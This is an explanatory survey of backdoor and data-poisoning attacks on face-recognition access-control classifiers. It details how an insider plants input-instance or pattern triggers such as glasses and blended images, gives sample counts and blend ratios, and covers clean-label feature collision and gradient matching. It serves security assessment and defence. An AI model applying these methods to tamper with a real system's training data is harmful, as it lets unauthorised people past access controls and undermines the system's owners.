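# Input-instance-key and pattern-key backdoors in learned classifiers

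## Face-recognition access control, poisoned training data and the two kinds of key

In a face-recognition access system, a camera photographs the person at the door, a model matches the photograph to an employee, and the door opens if that employee is allowed to enter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describe such a system as a replacement for the staff badge and mention the Chinese internet company Baidu as a company that already used one. They study what happens when someone tampers with the photographs used to train the model. The trained model can then contain a backdoor, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance on certain inputs and work normally on all others. For example, the system could still identify staff correctly but identify the attacker as a senior manager and open the door.

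The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means malicious code that lets its author in, for instance through a secret password. In a model trained on poisoned data, the backdoor is in the learned numerical parameters rather than the code, so an auditor could read every line of the door system's source code and find nothing wrong.

### The classifier and its training set

The model is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Here the input is a photograph and the label is a name. The system's owner collects a training set of photographs labelled with the correct names, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those names, so nobody has to write rules for recognising each employee. Chen and colleagues assembled around 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people for their experiments.

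The model returns its best label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The owner sets a confidence threshold and rejects any answer below it, so that the door does not open on an uncertain match. The 2017 experiments used a threshold of 0.85 and treated less confident answers as "not sure".

A closed-set classifier can only choose among the people in its training set. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) contrasts this with the open-set case, where the people at the camera need not appear in the training data and the system judges whether two faces match, for example by comparing face embeddings (vectors computed from the faces). A closed-set classifier must be retrained to enrol a new employee, which an open-set system doesn't require, and each retraining gives someone another chance to tamper with the data.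 The 2017 experiments all concern closed-set classifiers.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

Data poisoning means tampering with the training set. Its older form aims to make the model worse in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of spam emails stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trains on them starts to throw away good messages. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal this kind of damage. At a door controlled by face recognition, complaints from employees who cannot get in would reveal it even sooner.

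A backdoor barely changes a model's test accuracy. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on held-out test samples cannot reveal a backdoor, because none of those samples triggers it. This helps the attacker, who needs the model to pass its acceptance test and go into service.

An evasion attack leaves the training data and the model intact and alters only the input. The closest comparison for a face-recognition door is a 2016 attack by Sharif and colleagues, who printed a specially computed pattern on a pair of glasses so that the wearer passed for someone else. According to Chen and colleagues, each wearer needed a separately crafted pair. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks an ordinary pair of glasses, and the model learns during training to respond to it. Anyone who knows which pair it is can then use it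 to trigger the backdoor.

A universal adversarial patch is a form of evasion that looks very like a backdoor from outside. It is a computed pattern that fools an untampered model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a kind of "ghost" backdoor but give two differences. The patch's appearance depends on the model, whereas the attacker can choose a backdoor pattern freely. Patches also usually succeed less often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. A tester who finds a pattern that opens the door has therefore found a weakness, but has not yet shown that anyone poisoned the data.

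### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who belongs to the team that collects and labels the data, or has infiltrated it. Companies typically run such teams in-house, and one compromised member is enough for the attack. The attacker can add n poisoned samples to a training set of N genuine ones, with n far smaller than N, and chooses the image and label of each. The attacker does not know the model's architecture (the layout of the network) or its parameters, has seen none of the genuine training data, and cannot interfere with the training run. To reproduce this lack of access to the training data in their experiments, Chen and colleagues split their images into three non-overlapping sets for training, making poisoned samples and testing.

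Earlier poisoning studies mostly let the attacker control much more of the training data, sometimes a fifth of it. Chen and colleagues aim to use only between about five and a few tens of poisoned samples. They also want the key to be hard to notice for a person who looks through those samples, and the backdoor to work with a physical object in front of a real camera. An insider could edit the model's parameters directly, but that requires access to the model itself, and later retraining on clean data may undo the edit.

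The assumptions still favor the attacker in allowing poisoned samples to have false labels. Each sample shows one person under another person's name, so a colleague who compares pictures with names could object to it. Later researchers studied the harder case of clean-label poisoning, in which every added sample has a label that a human checker would accept. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. Anyone judging a real system should therefore find out early who can write labels into the training set and whether a second person ever looks at them.

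Also in 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described an attack called BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues list as the first backdoor poisoning attack, with Chen and colleagues' as concurrent. BadNets put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to the target label. In one experiment, according to Gao and colleagues, a square in the corner of images of handwritten digits produced the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In another, a yellow sticker caused a traffic-sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, according to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022).

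The two papers assume attackers with different levels of access. BadNets supposes that a customer has outsourced all of the training to a dishonest firm. Gao and colleagues classify both papers as describing attacks by a third party with access to the training data and the model. This misclassifies the paper by Chen and colleagues, whose attacker has access to neither. The difference matters when comparing success rates. Gao and colleagues attribute the near-perfect rates of outsourced-training attacks to the attacker's full control of the process, and an insider who can only slip a few photographs into the training data should not expect to do as well by default.

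### Target label, key and backdoor instances

Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor attacker by a triple (y^t, k, Σ). Let X be the set of possible inputs, Y the list of labels, and f the trained classifier, so f(x) is the label it gives to input x.

- y^t is the target label, a member of Y. At the door it is the name of an employee with wide access.
- k is the key, the secret from which the attacker makes inputs that activate the backdoor.
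- Σ is a function that turns the key into a set of inputs, Σ(k). Each member of the set is a backdoor instance, an image that the attacker can show to the model to obtain the target label.

The attacker wants f(x) = y^t with high probability, say above 90%, for inputs x in Σ(k). The attacker also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

The attacker makes n images x₁, …, xₙ from the key, labels them all y^t, and adds the pairs (x₁, y^t), …, (xₙ, y^t) to the genuine training set D. The owner, unaware of this, trains on the enlarged set as usual. Later, the attacker makes a new image from the same key and presents it. This image need not be one of the n poisoned samples, and an image captured by a real camera will never match one of them pixel for pixel. The attack depends on the model generalising from the poisoned samples to new members of Σ(k), by the same process that lets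 it recognise an employee in a new photograph.

The two strategies differ in what k is and in how wide Σ(k) is.

With an input-instance key, k is a single input, such as one photograph, and the set Σ(k) contains only that photograph and close variants of it. The variants are included because cameras change the picture a little each time. Suppose a member of the data team wants to get into the server room. He makes several slightly different copies of a photograph of his own face, labels them with the name of the head of IT, and adds them to the training set. After the next retraining, he shows his face to the camera and the system identifies him as the head of IT, provided the backdoor tolerates enough variation. If it tolerates less, he has to present something much closer to the original photograph. A friend's face would not work, because it is not a variant of the photograph. In the 2017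 experiments, five poisoned samples were enough for this strategy.

With a pattern key, k is a visual pattern, often called a trigger, and Σ(k) contains any input that carries the pattern. Suppose the same insider chooses reading glasses with an unusual frame and adds photographs of various people wearing them to the training data, all labelled as the head of IT. The system should then take him for the head of IT when he wears the glasses, and do the same for anyone he lends them to, even someone who has never been near the building. Chen and colleagues needed around 50 poisoned samples to reach a success rate of about 90% with their more effective glasses patterns.

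They say that a pattern "typically" lies outside the input space, and the qualifier is needed. A picture of glasses is not a photograph of a face, but another of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the entire photograph, and the model accepts a cartoon image as input. When they fed the cartoon by itself to the poisoned models, the models always output the target label. The width of Σ(k) is therefore a more dependable test than whether the key lies in the input space. It also determines whether the backdoor admits one person (or someone holding one picture) or anybody with the right accessory, which is what an access-control manager cares about.

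### Three measurements

The attack success rate is the share of backdoor instances that the model gives the target label. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if its confidence was above 0.85, as a cautious access-control system would. The rate applies only to the particular Σ tested. If the test images are digital copies of one photograph with a little random noise, a rate of 100% means that the model gives such copies the target label. It does not show how the model would classify a live face under corridor lighting, because live images come from a larger set.

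Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs that carry no key. Chen and colleagues call it standard test accuracy, and Gao and colleagues call it clean data accuracy. It can indicate poisoning only when compared with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on untampered data, which was 97.83% in the 2017 experiments. A successful attacker keeps the gap too small to notice. A buyer who receives only one model usually has no untampered version to compare it with, and even if the two were equally accurate, the buyer's model could still contain a backdoor.

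The wrong-key rate is the share of inputs made with a different key that still receive the target label. If the key is one pair of sunglasses, the experimenter tests other pairs. Chen and colleagues left out images whose true label was the target label, since that label would be correct for them. They also dropped the 0.85 confidence threshold, so that low-confidence errors counted too. The rate was still 0% in every test. This helps the attacker because other intruders cannot use the backdoor, and an employee who buys new sunglasses will not trigger it and start an investigation.

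A backdoor with a wrong-key rate of zero may still be usable by someone without the key. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, started from classifiers with an ordinary pattern backdoor and constructed several effective substitute triggers, using neither the original trigger nor the training data. Their method works on the trained model and has a person in the loop. They conclude that poisoning a classifier opens it to anyone with access to it. The wrong keys in the 2017 experiments were just other patterns, and nobody had searched for ones that work. The zero rate therefore rules out luck and simple guessing with patterns like those tested, but it is little evidence about an adversary who can study the model, as a supplier's engineer might and someone standing at the door could not.

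### Which attacks authors call backdoors

Later authors disagree on whether the input-instance strategy is a backdoor. Some follow the 2017 usage. Guo and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by what activates them, either a fixed pixel pattern laid over any image or "a specific input picture". *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) also calls both cases "backdoor attacks", and divides them into "backdoor trigger attacks" and "targeted data poisoning".

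Other papers reserve the word "backdoor" for pattern-key attacks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks by the attacker's access to inputs when the model is used. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) calls the single-input case "triggerless" and contrasts it with a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the input and the model misclassifies any image with that trigger rather than one particular sample. Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, and put attacks on a single chosen input under "targeted".

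NIST's 2025 taxonomy belongs with this second group. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines a targeted poisoning attack as "a poisoning attack that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples". A backdoor poisoning attack "causes a model to perform an adversary-selected behaviour", and does so "in response to inputs that follow a particular backdoor pattern". The backdoor pattern is "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" that triggers this behaviour in a poisoned model, such as a square of white pixels. The pattern may also be called a "trojan".

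| Source | The key is one input | The key is a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | input-instance-key backdoor attack | pattern-key backdoor attack |
| Guo and colleagues | backdoor attack with a specific input picture | backdoor attack with a fixed pixel pattern |
| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | targeted data poisoning, as a kind of backdoor attack | backdoor trigger attack |
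| *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* | triggerless poisoning | backdoor poisoning |
| Cinà and colleagues | targeted poisoning | backdoor poisoning |
| Vassilev and colleagues | targeted poisoning | backdoor poisoning |

Under NIST's definitions, the insider who mislabels copies of his own photograph commits targeted poisoning, and the insider with the reading glasses commits backdoor poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues nearly describe the first insider's method when they note that an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several samples with the target label. But they mention only the blended patterns when they cite the 2017 paper, so a reader who knows that paper only through their taxonomy would not learn that it contains an input-instance strategy. That strategy also fits the definition of targeted poisoning slightly loosely, because Σ(k) covers a photograph and its variants,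 not just a few listed samples.

Using "backdoor" for both kinds of key makes some sense in access control, because either key lets an unauthorised person through the door while the model keeps its accuracy. Reserving the word for pattern keys reflects a real difference in what the attacker must do at the camera. The split in usage also affects searches for defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe the literature on backdoor mitigation as vast compared with that on other poisoning attacks, and targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. A search for "backdoor" will mostly return methods for finding patterns. Work on the single-input case is largely listed under "targeted" or "triggerless" poisoning, and most of it assumes clean labels, so its results do not apply directly to an insider who can write false ones.

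A few attacks do not fit neatly into either strategy. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack by Doan and colleagues in which a generator computes a separate invisible pattern for each image. No single pattern recurs, but the generator serves as the key and Σ(k) is wide, so this is best treated as a pattern key. Naturally occurring patterns are also best treated as pattern keys, such as the sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and colleagues used against face recognition, or the arched eyebrows in an example from Gao and colleagues. Here Σ(k) may include people who do not know about the attack, and one of them may trigger it by accident. Subpopulation attacks are the hardest to classify. The attacker poisons the model's answers for an entire subgroup of inputs that share certain features, without adding anything to the image. Vassilev and colleagues class these attacks as targeted poisoning,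 although the set of affected inputs can be far wider than one photograph and its variants.

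## Teaching the model one chosen input

An input-instance key needs several slightly different copies of one photograph, and Chen and colleagues made them by adding random noise. A colour image of height H and width W is a list of H × W × 3 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and each number lies between 0 and 255. For a key k, they defined the set of backdoor instances as

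Σ_rand(k) = { clip(k + δ) : δ ∈ [−5, 5]^(H×W×3) }

Here δ holds one noise value between −5 and 5 for every number in the image. The function clip raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers those above 255 to 255, so the output is still a valid image. Five levels are about 2% of the scale, so the copies look the same to a person, but they are different inputs to the network because the noise changes values throughout the image.

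Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the fact that the poisoned samples and the later backdoor instances both come from Σ_rand(k). A large network can fit nearly all of its training data, including a few mislabelled copies, and a model that fits samples from a distribution usually does well on new samples from it.

### The five-sample experiment

The video frames came from YouTube Aligned Face and were already cropped and aligned around the face. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, leaving 1,283 of 1,595 people, and set aside ten images of each person for testing. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network, from scratch on images shrunk to 47 × 55 pixels. Training ran for 450 rounds, each with 90 images per person so that people with many frames did not dominate.

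For each run they picked a face image at random as the key and a different person at random as the target label. In one run, they labelled five noisy copies of a photograph of Kevin Satterfield as "Louisa Baileche", added them to the training set and trained the network in the usual way. They then tested the network on the key and on 20 variants that were not in the training set.

In all ten runs, the model gave the target label to every image, with a confidence close to 1. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, close to the untampered model's 97.83%, and the wrong-key rate was 0%. Five samples are a tiny share of the roughly 600,000 images, but a much larger share of the images labeled with the target's name.

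The attack also worked on a network that had mostly learned from clean data. Chen and colleagues started with VGG-Face, a 38-layer network already trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned set. Five poisoned samples again gave a success rate of 100%. A company that downloads a trustworthy face network and trains only the final layer on photographs of its staff can therefore still be attacked through those photographs.

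### What the successful runs support

Ten successes in ten runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 74% on the success rate of such runs. If a run succeeds with probability p, ten successes in a row have probability p¹⁰, which drops below 5% when p is below about 0.74. The 21 test images in a run share one key and one trained model, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Counting all 210 images as separate trials would therefore wrongly raise the bound to nearly 99%.

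Even with a bound of 74%, the attack is a serious threat to a system that controls a door. The more serious limitation is that every test image was the key, with or without a little added noise. Convolutional layers, which make up most of a network like DeepID, sum over neighbouring pixels, and independent noise largely cancels out in such sums. The network was in effect tested on the same picture it had learned. A new photograph of the same person differs in pose, expression and lighting, and these differences are far larger than the noise and do not cancel out.

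Chen and colleagues later repeated the attack with photographs from a real camera. Five friends were each photographed from five angles in two different pairs of glasses, which gave 50 images. With five poisoned samples, the attack succeeded with any of the 50 images as the key. If each photograph had its own training run, which the paper does not specify, the lower bound would rise to about 94%, though for only five people. But each photograph again served as its own key. Chen and colleagues had five angles of each friend in the same glasses, but they do not report poisoning with one and testing with the other four. The experiment shows that a photograph from a real camera can be a key, which is a weaker result than showing that a live face can open the door.

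The other two measurements, clean accuracy and the wrong-key rate, do not show whether the backdoor spread to other photographs of the person in the key. That person has ten images in a test set of 12,830, so misclassifying all of them would lower clean accuracy by less than 0.08 percentage points, while the ten runs differed by up to 0.35 points. Chen and colleagues do not say whether any of the wrong keys showed the same person as the right one, and a key chosen at random from 1,283 people would almost always show someone else.

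### Why a network can learn an isolated exception

A network can learn from five mislabelled copies even though its training data also includes plenty of correctly labelled faces. Two theories explain why training fits the five wrong labels instead of leaving them as errors.

The first comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He defines how far a training procedure A memorises the label of example i in a dataset S:

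mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without example i]

Here h is the trained model. A value near 1 means the model gives xᵢ its recorded label only if that example was in the training set. Networks are very good at memorizing labels in this way. Feldman points out that standard procedures reach more than 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when all the labels are random.

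His explanation is that accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain many subpopulations just once. Such a lone example may be a freak that never recurs. It may also represent a group that makes up about 1/n of all data, in which case the model will probably meet it again. One example is too little to tell which, so a procedure that wants the second kind right has to memorise the first kind too. Feldman puts a price on refusing:

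error(A) ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples that A gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once. The numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only example of their subpopulation, and failing to fit them raises a learner's error by about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15% with ten classes.

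Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image collections. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equal number of random examples. The images with the highest values were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, as the theory predicts. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes from this that mislabelled samples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), accepts that memorisation is necessary in these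 theoretical settings but finds it unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets.

The definition can miss poisoned samples because it removes only one example at a time. If an attacker has added five near-identical copies, removing one leaves four from which the model can learn the same false label, so each copy could get a low memorisation value. One would have to remove all five together, which is a reason to search the data for near-duplicates first.

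The second theory, from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), concerns how much capacity a type of classifier has left after learning its real task. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, D the distribution of ordinary inputs and h* the correct labelling. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for any assignment of one label to each set, H contains a classifier that gives those labels and still agrees with h* with probability 1 on inputs drawn from D.

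One of their examples is close to an input-instance key. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a classifier may switch between its two labels at most d times along the line. The true labelling needs s switches. Making an exception of a single point takes two more, one just before the point and one just after it, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. The exception does not reduce accuracy, because a single point has zero probability.

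In another of their examples the capacity is zero. The classifiers are straight boundaries through a fixed point, and the ordinary data fill the whole region on both sides of the true boundary, so any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some of the data. If the data occupy only s of the d available dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, because the classifier can change in the empty directions without affecting how it classifies ordinary data. Face photographs are closer to this second case because they make up a tiny part of all possible images, and a deep network has more parameters than it needs to classify them.

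Manoj and Blum study a setting with two labels, a trigger that the attacker can apply to many inputs, and a learner that minimises its training error. They prove that a capacity of at least one, measured on the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor in this setting. The definition of capacity would allow Σ_rand(k) as one of the sets, but the theorems are about triggers, so applying them to one photograph among 1,283 identities is an inference.

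The theories have different implications for a model's owner. On the excess-capacity account, adding genuine photographs does not dilute the attack, because the number of poisoned samples sufficient for it depends on the flexibility of the classifiers and the success rate the attacker wants, and does not grow with the size of the clean training set. This is consistent with five samples working among 600,000, although the formula would give a far larger number for a deep network. A capacity of k also lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once. The remedy would be to use a classifier with less excess capacity.

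If Feldman is right, remedies that limit memorisation, such as strong regularisation or a smaller model, will reduce accuracy on rare cases. Feldman and Zhang warn that the loss falls disproportionately on under-represented groups. In a system that controls a door, those could be the employees it already recognises least well.

### Whether the exception spreads to other photographs

The two theories also differ on whether a false label taught for one photograph carries over to new photographs of the same person, a question the 2017 experiments left open. The ideal backdoor of Manoj and Blum leaves every ordinary input correct, so an ordinary new photograph of the attacker would get its true label. Feldman assumes what he calls coupling, a correlation between a model's prediction on one example and its predictions on others from the same subpopulation. Without coupling, memorising one picture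 of a rare bird would not help the model classify the next. He proves that coupling holds for some simple classifiers and argues that deep networks are likely to show it too. If they do, a false label on one photograph should carry over to similar ones.

How far the wrong label carries over to other photographs of the same person probably depends on whether the attacker is enrolled. Feldman notes that when a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many other examples, the model can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. This applies to an employee with dozens of correctly labelled photographs in the training set. The network can still learn the five copies as an exception, as the 2017 runs with enrolled people show, but the correct photographs teach it to give similar images the employee's own name. An outsider has no correct photographs in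 the set. The five copies are the only evidence the network has about his face, and a closed-set classifier has no label for "stranger", so his other photographs may well get the target label too, if the confidence threshold allows it. The five friends in the camera test were presumably outsiders. An insider who wants to admit an accomplice may therefore have better prospects than one who wants to pass as his own manager, but this is a deduction from the theory, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the two cases.

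The closest measurements again come from Feldman and Zhang. They also estimated influence, the change in a model's accuracy on one test image when a particular training image is present. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended on a single training image. Memorised images therefore affect a model's accuracy on other images. To check how much, they removed all the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from about 72% to 45%.

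The effect is stronger between images that look more alike. Influences above 0.4 were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences found were below 0.4, between images that were visually very similar but mostly not from the same series. This suggests that a poisoned photograph of a face would strongly affect other shots from the same sitting and more weakly affect a picture taken on another day. The comparison is loose because the pairs are correctly labelled images of the same class, each influence is that of one image rather than five copies, and the collections contain mostly animals and objects.

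*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. If the same is true of examples with false labels, a memorised face might affect how the model classifies a photograph that shares only some of that face's features, but nobody has shown this for poisoned faces.

On this evidence, an assessor should treat the input-instance attack as demonstrated for an intruder who can submit an image very close to the original, but as plausible and unproven for one who appears in person. An assessor could easily test the second case by poisoning a copy of the training set with five variants of one photograph, retraining the model, and showing it photographs of the same person taken on other days, once for an enrolled employee and once for an outsider.

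### Reaching one input without false labels

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could write false labels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead tried to reach a single chosen input by clean-label poisoning.

Suppose the insider wants his own photograph k to pass as the head of IT, but a colleague checks every name. He takes a genuine photograph b of the head of IT and alters it slightly. To a person the altered image p still shows the head of IT, and its label is correct. Inside the network it resembles k. Let φ(x) be the features of image x, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer chooses a label. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

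‖φ(x) − φ(k)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the picture's features towards those of the key, the second keeps the picture close to the genuine photograph, and β sets the balance between them. In training, the final layer has to learn to put p on the head of IT's side of the boundary. The key has nearly the same features, so it tends to fall on that side too. This technique is called feature collision.

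Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a network that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. They kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only its last layer, on 900 images of each kind and one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 different keys and succeeded every time, typically with a confidence above 99%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. They explain that the task was so easy because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was certain to fit all of them, including the poisoned one. A door system trained on hundreds of thousands of images would not be certain to fit every image.

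The attack is much harder when the owner retrains the whole network, because the early layers change so that p again has the features of an ordinary photograph of its own class and no longer those of the key. With 50 poisoned images and an additional step they call watermarking, Shafahi and colleagues reached success rates of up to 60% on small images. All layers were trainable in that experiment, so Cinà and colleagues' claim that feature collision fails if the feature extractor is updated is too strong. They also write that it works only in fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it started from pre-trained weights and so is no evidence about a network trained from scratch.

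To compute φ, the attacker must know the network and its parameters, but not the rest of the training data. Chen's attacker needs to know none of these. The network and its parameters may be easy to obtain, because many companies build on public pre-trained networks that anyone can download. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) relaxed the requirement to know the network by making poisoned images that also work on networks the attacker has not seen.

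Training from scratch remained an obstacle until 2020, when *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against networks with random starting parameters. Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, extended this to the full ImageNet collection by matching gradients instead of features. A gradient tells the training procedure how to adjust each parameter in order to reduce the error on an example. Let g* be the gradient for the key with the target label, the mislabelled example that the attacker is not able to add. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the i-th altered image with its correct label. The attacker alters the images so as to minimise

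1 − average over i of cos(gᵢ, g*)

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. If the gradients match well, each training step on the harmless-looking images moves the parameters much as a step on the mislabelled key would. The attack therefore imitates the 2017 input-instance strategy without its conspicuous false label.

*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that gradient matching needs several hundred poisoned images to make a network reliably misclassify a single small image, even with fairly large alterations. Earlier attackers altered images picked at random from the clean data. Souri and colleagues instead use an image generator to produce new images that look natural and are already close to effective poisons, then apply gradient matching to them. They report higher success rates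 with far fewer poisoned images, and participants in a human study found that the images still matched their labels. Their standard attacker can read the training set and knows the architecture but not the parameters, though they also report success when the attacker does not know the architecture.

Clean-label attacks on a single input have progressed from a fixed network with a retrained last layer to networks trained from scratch, and the number of images they need has begun to fall. The published rates come from different datasets and budgets, so finding the strongest method would require a benchmark with equal budgets. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could control how a face-recognition system identifies a chosen person, but their experiments, like those from 2017, target one stored image. Whether the attack would work on the new images a camera takes each time that person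 appears is still an open question.

The owner can block the five-sample attack by having a second person check the labels. This check gives little protection against a member of the data team who can read the training set and knows which network the company uses and how to compute the alterations.

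## Teaching the model a visual pattern

A pattern key has to work on any face, so the attacker's poisoned samples show one pattern on many different people. Chen and colleagues describe a pattern-injection function Π(k, x) that combines the pattern k and an ordinary photograph x into one image. The attacker uses Π to make the poisoned samples and, later, the backdoor instances.

### Three ways to combine a pattern with a face

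Blended injection mixes the pattern into the whole photograph:

Π_blend(k, x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here α is the blend ratio. Suppose one pixel has the value 120 in the face and 250 in the pattern. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the new value is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 120 = 146, which is clearly brighter. At 0.02 it is 122.6, and hardly anyone would notice. A ratio of 0.02 changes any value by at most 5.1 levels, about as much as the noise on the copies of an input-instance key. Unlike that noise, which was different in every copy, the pattern is the same in every poisoned sample, so the network can learn it.

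Any image can serve as the pattern. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured pixels. The blend covers the entire photograph, including the background, so an attacker can't wear the pattern in front of a camera and has to submit an image file instead.

Accessory injection pastes an object, such as a pair of glasses, onto the face. Let R(k) be the transparent part of the accessory image, where the face shows through. For the pixel at position (i, j):

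Π_accessory(k, x)ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ if (i, j) is outside R(k), and xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is in R(k)

The resulting image looks like a photograph of someone wearing the glasses, so the attacker can create a similar image at the door by wearing a real pair. But the glasses are just as visible in the poisoned samples, where a reviewer might notice the same pair on dozens of people.

Blended accessory injection keeps the shape of the accessory but makes it semi-transparent:

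Π_BA(k, x)ᵢⱼ = α · kᵢⱼ + (1 − α) · xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is outside R(k), and xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is in R(k)

The other two formulas are special cases of this one. If R(k) is empty, the pattern covers the whole image and the formula becomes Π_blend. If α is 1, the accessory is opaque and it becomes Π_accessory. The attacker can therefore use one ratio in training and another during the attack. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.2 in the poisoned samples, where they found the glasses hard to see, and to 1 during the attack, which corresponds to wearing the glasses normally. In the example above, the pixel under the frame has the value 146 in the training set and 250 at the door.

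### Success rates on DeepID

For the blended patterns, Chen and colleagues trained DeepID with 115 to 1,154 poisoned samples. They then blended the pattern into every face in the genuine dataset and measured the attack success rate. The table gives some of their results.

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned samples | Blend ratio in use | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
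| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 97.26% |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 97.26% |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 1,154 | 0.2 | 99.92% | 95.59% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 97.82% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 0.5 | 100% | 97.72% |

Making the pattern stronger when using the backdoor always raised the success rate. The cartoon worked after training at a ratio of 0.02, while the random pattern needed 0.2 to do well with 115 samples. But the cartoon is also easier to notice, so its lower ratio does not make it the better choice for an attacker. At 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark on the photograph but found the random pattern hard to see.

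Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned samples, compared with 97.83% for the untampered model. It fell to 95.59% with 1,154 samples and the cartoon blended in at a ratio of 0.02. At that ratio the poisoned samples are almost ordinary photographs with wrong labels, which probably explains the drop. The paper's summary that clean accuracy does not decrease holds only for the attacks with fewer poisoned samples.

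The attack needed fewer poisoned samples when the pattern was a pair of glasses pasted onto face images. Chen and colleagues took pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses from the internet and pasted them on in several sizes. With 57 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time using the medium size of either pair.

When the glasses were faint in training, the choice of glasses mattered much more. With the purple sunglasses, 57 samples were still enough for a success rate above 90%. The paper is inconsistent about which sizes achieved this. They are large and medium in the account of the results, but small and medium in the closing remarks. With the large black frames, 57 samples gave a success rate of 7.25%, and with the medium black frames, 115 samples gave only 22.13%. Every pair and size exceeded 90% with 577 samples. Clean accuracy was between 97.50%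 and 98.00% in all the experiments with glasses, and the wrong-key rate was again 0%.

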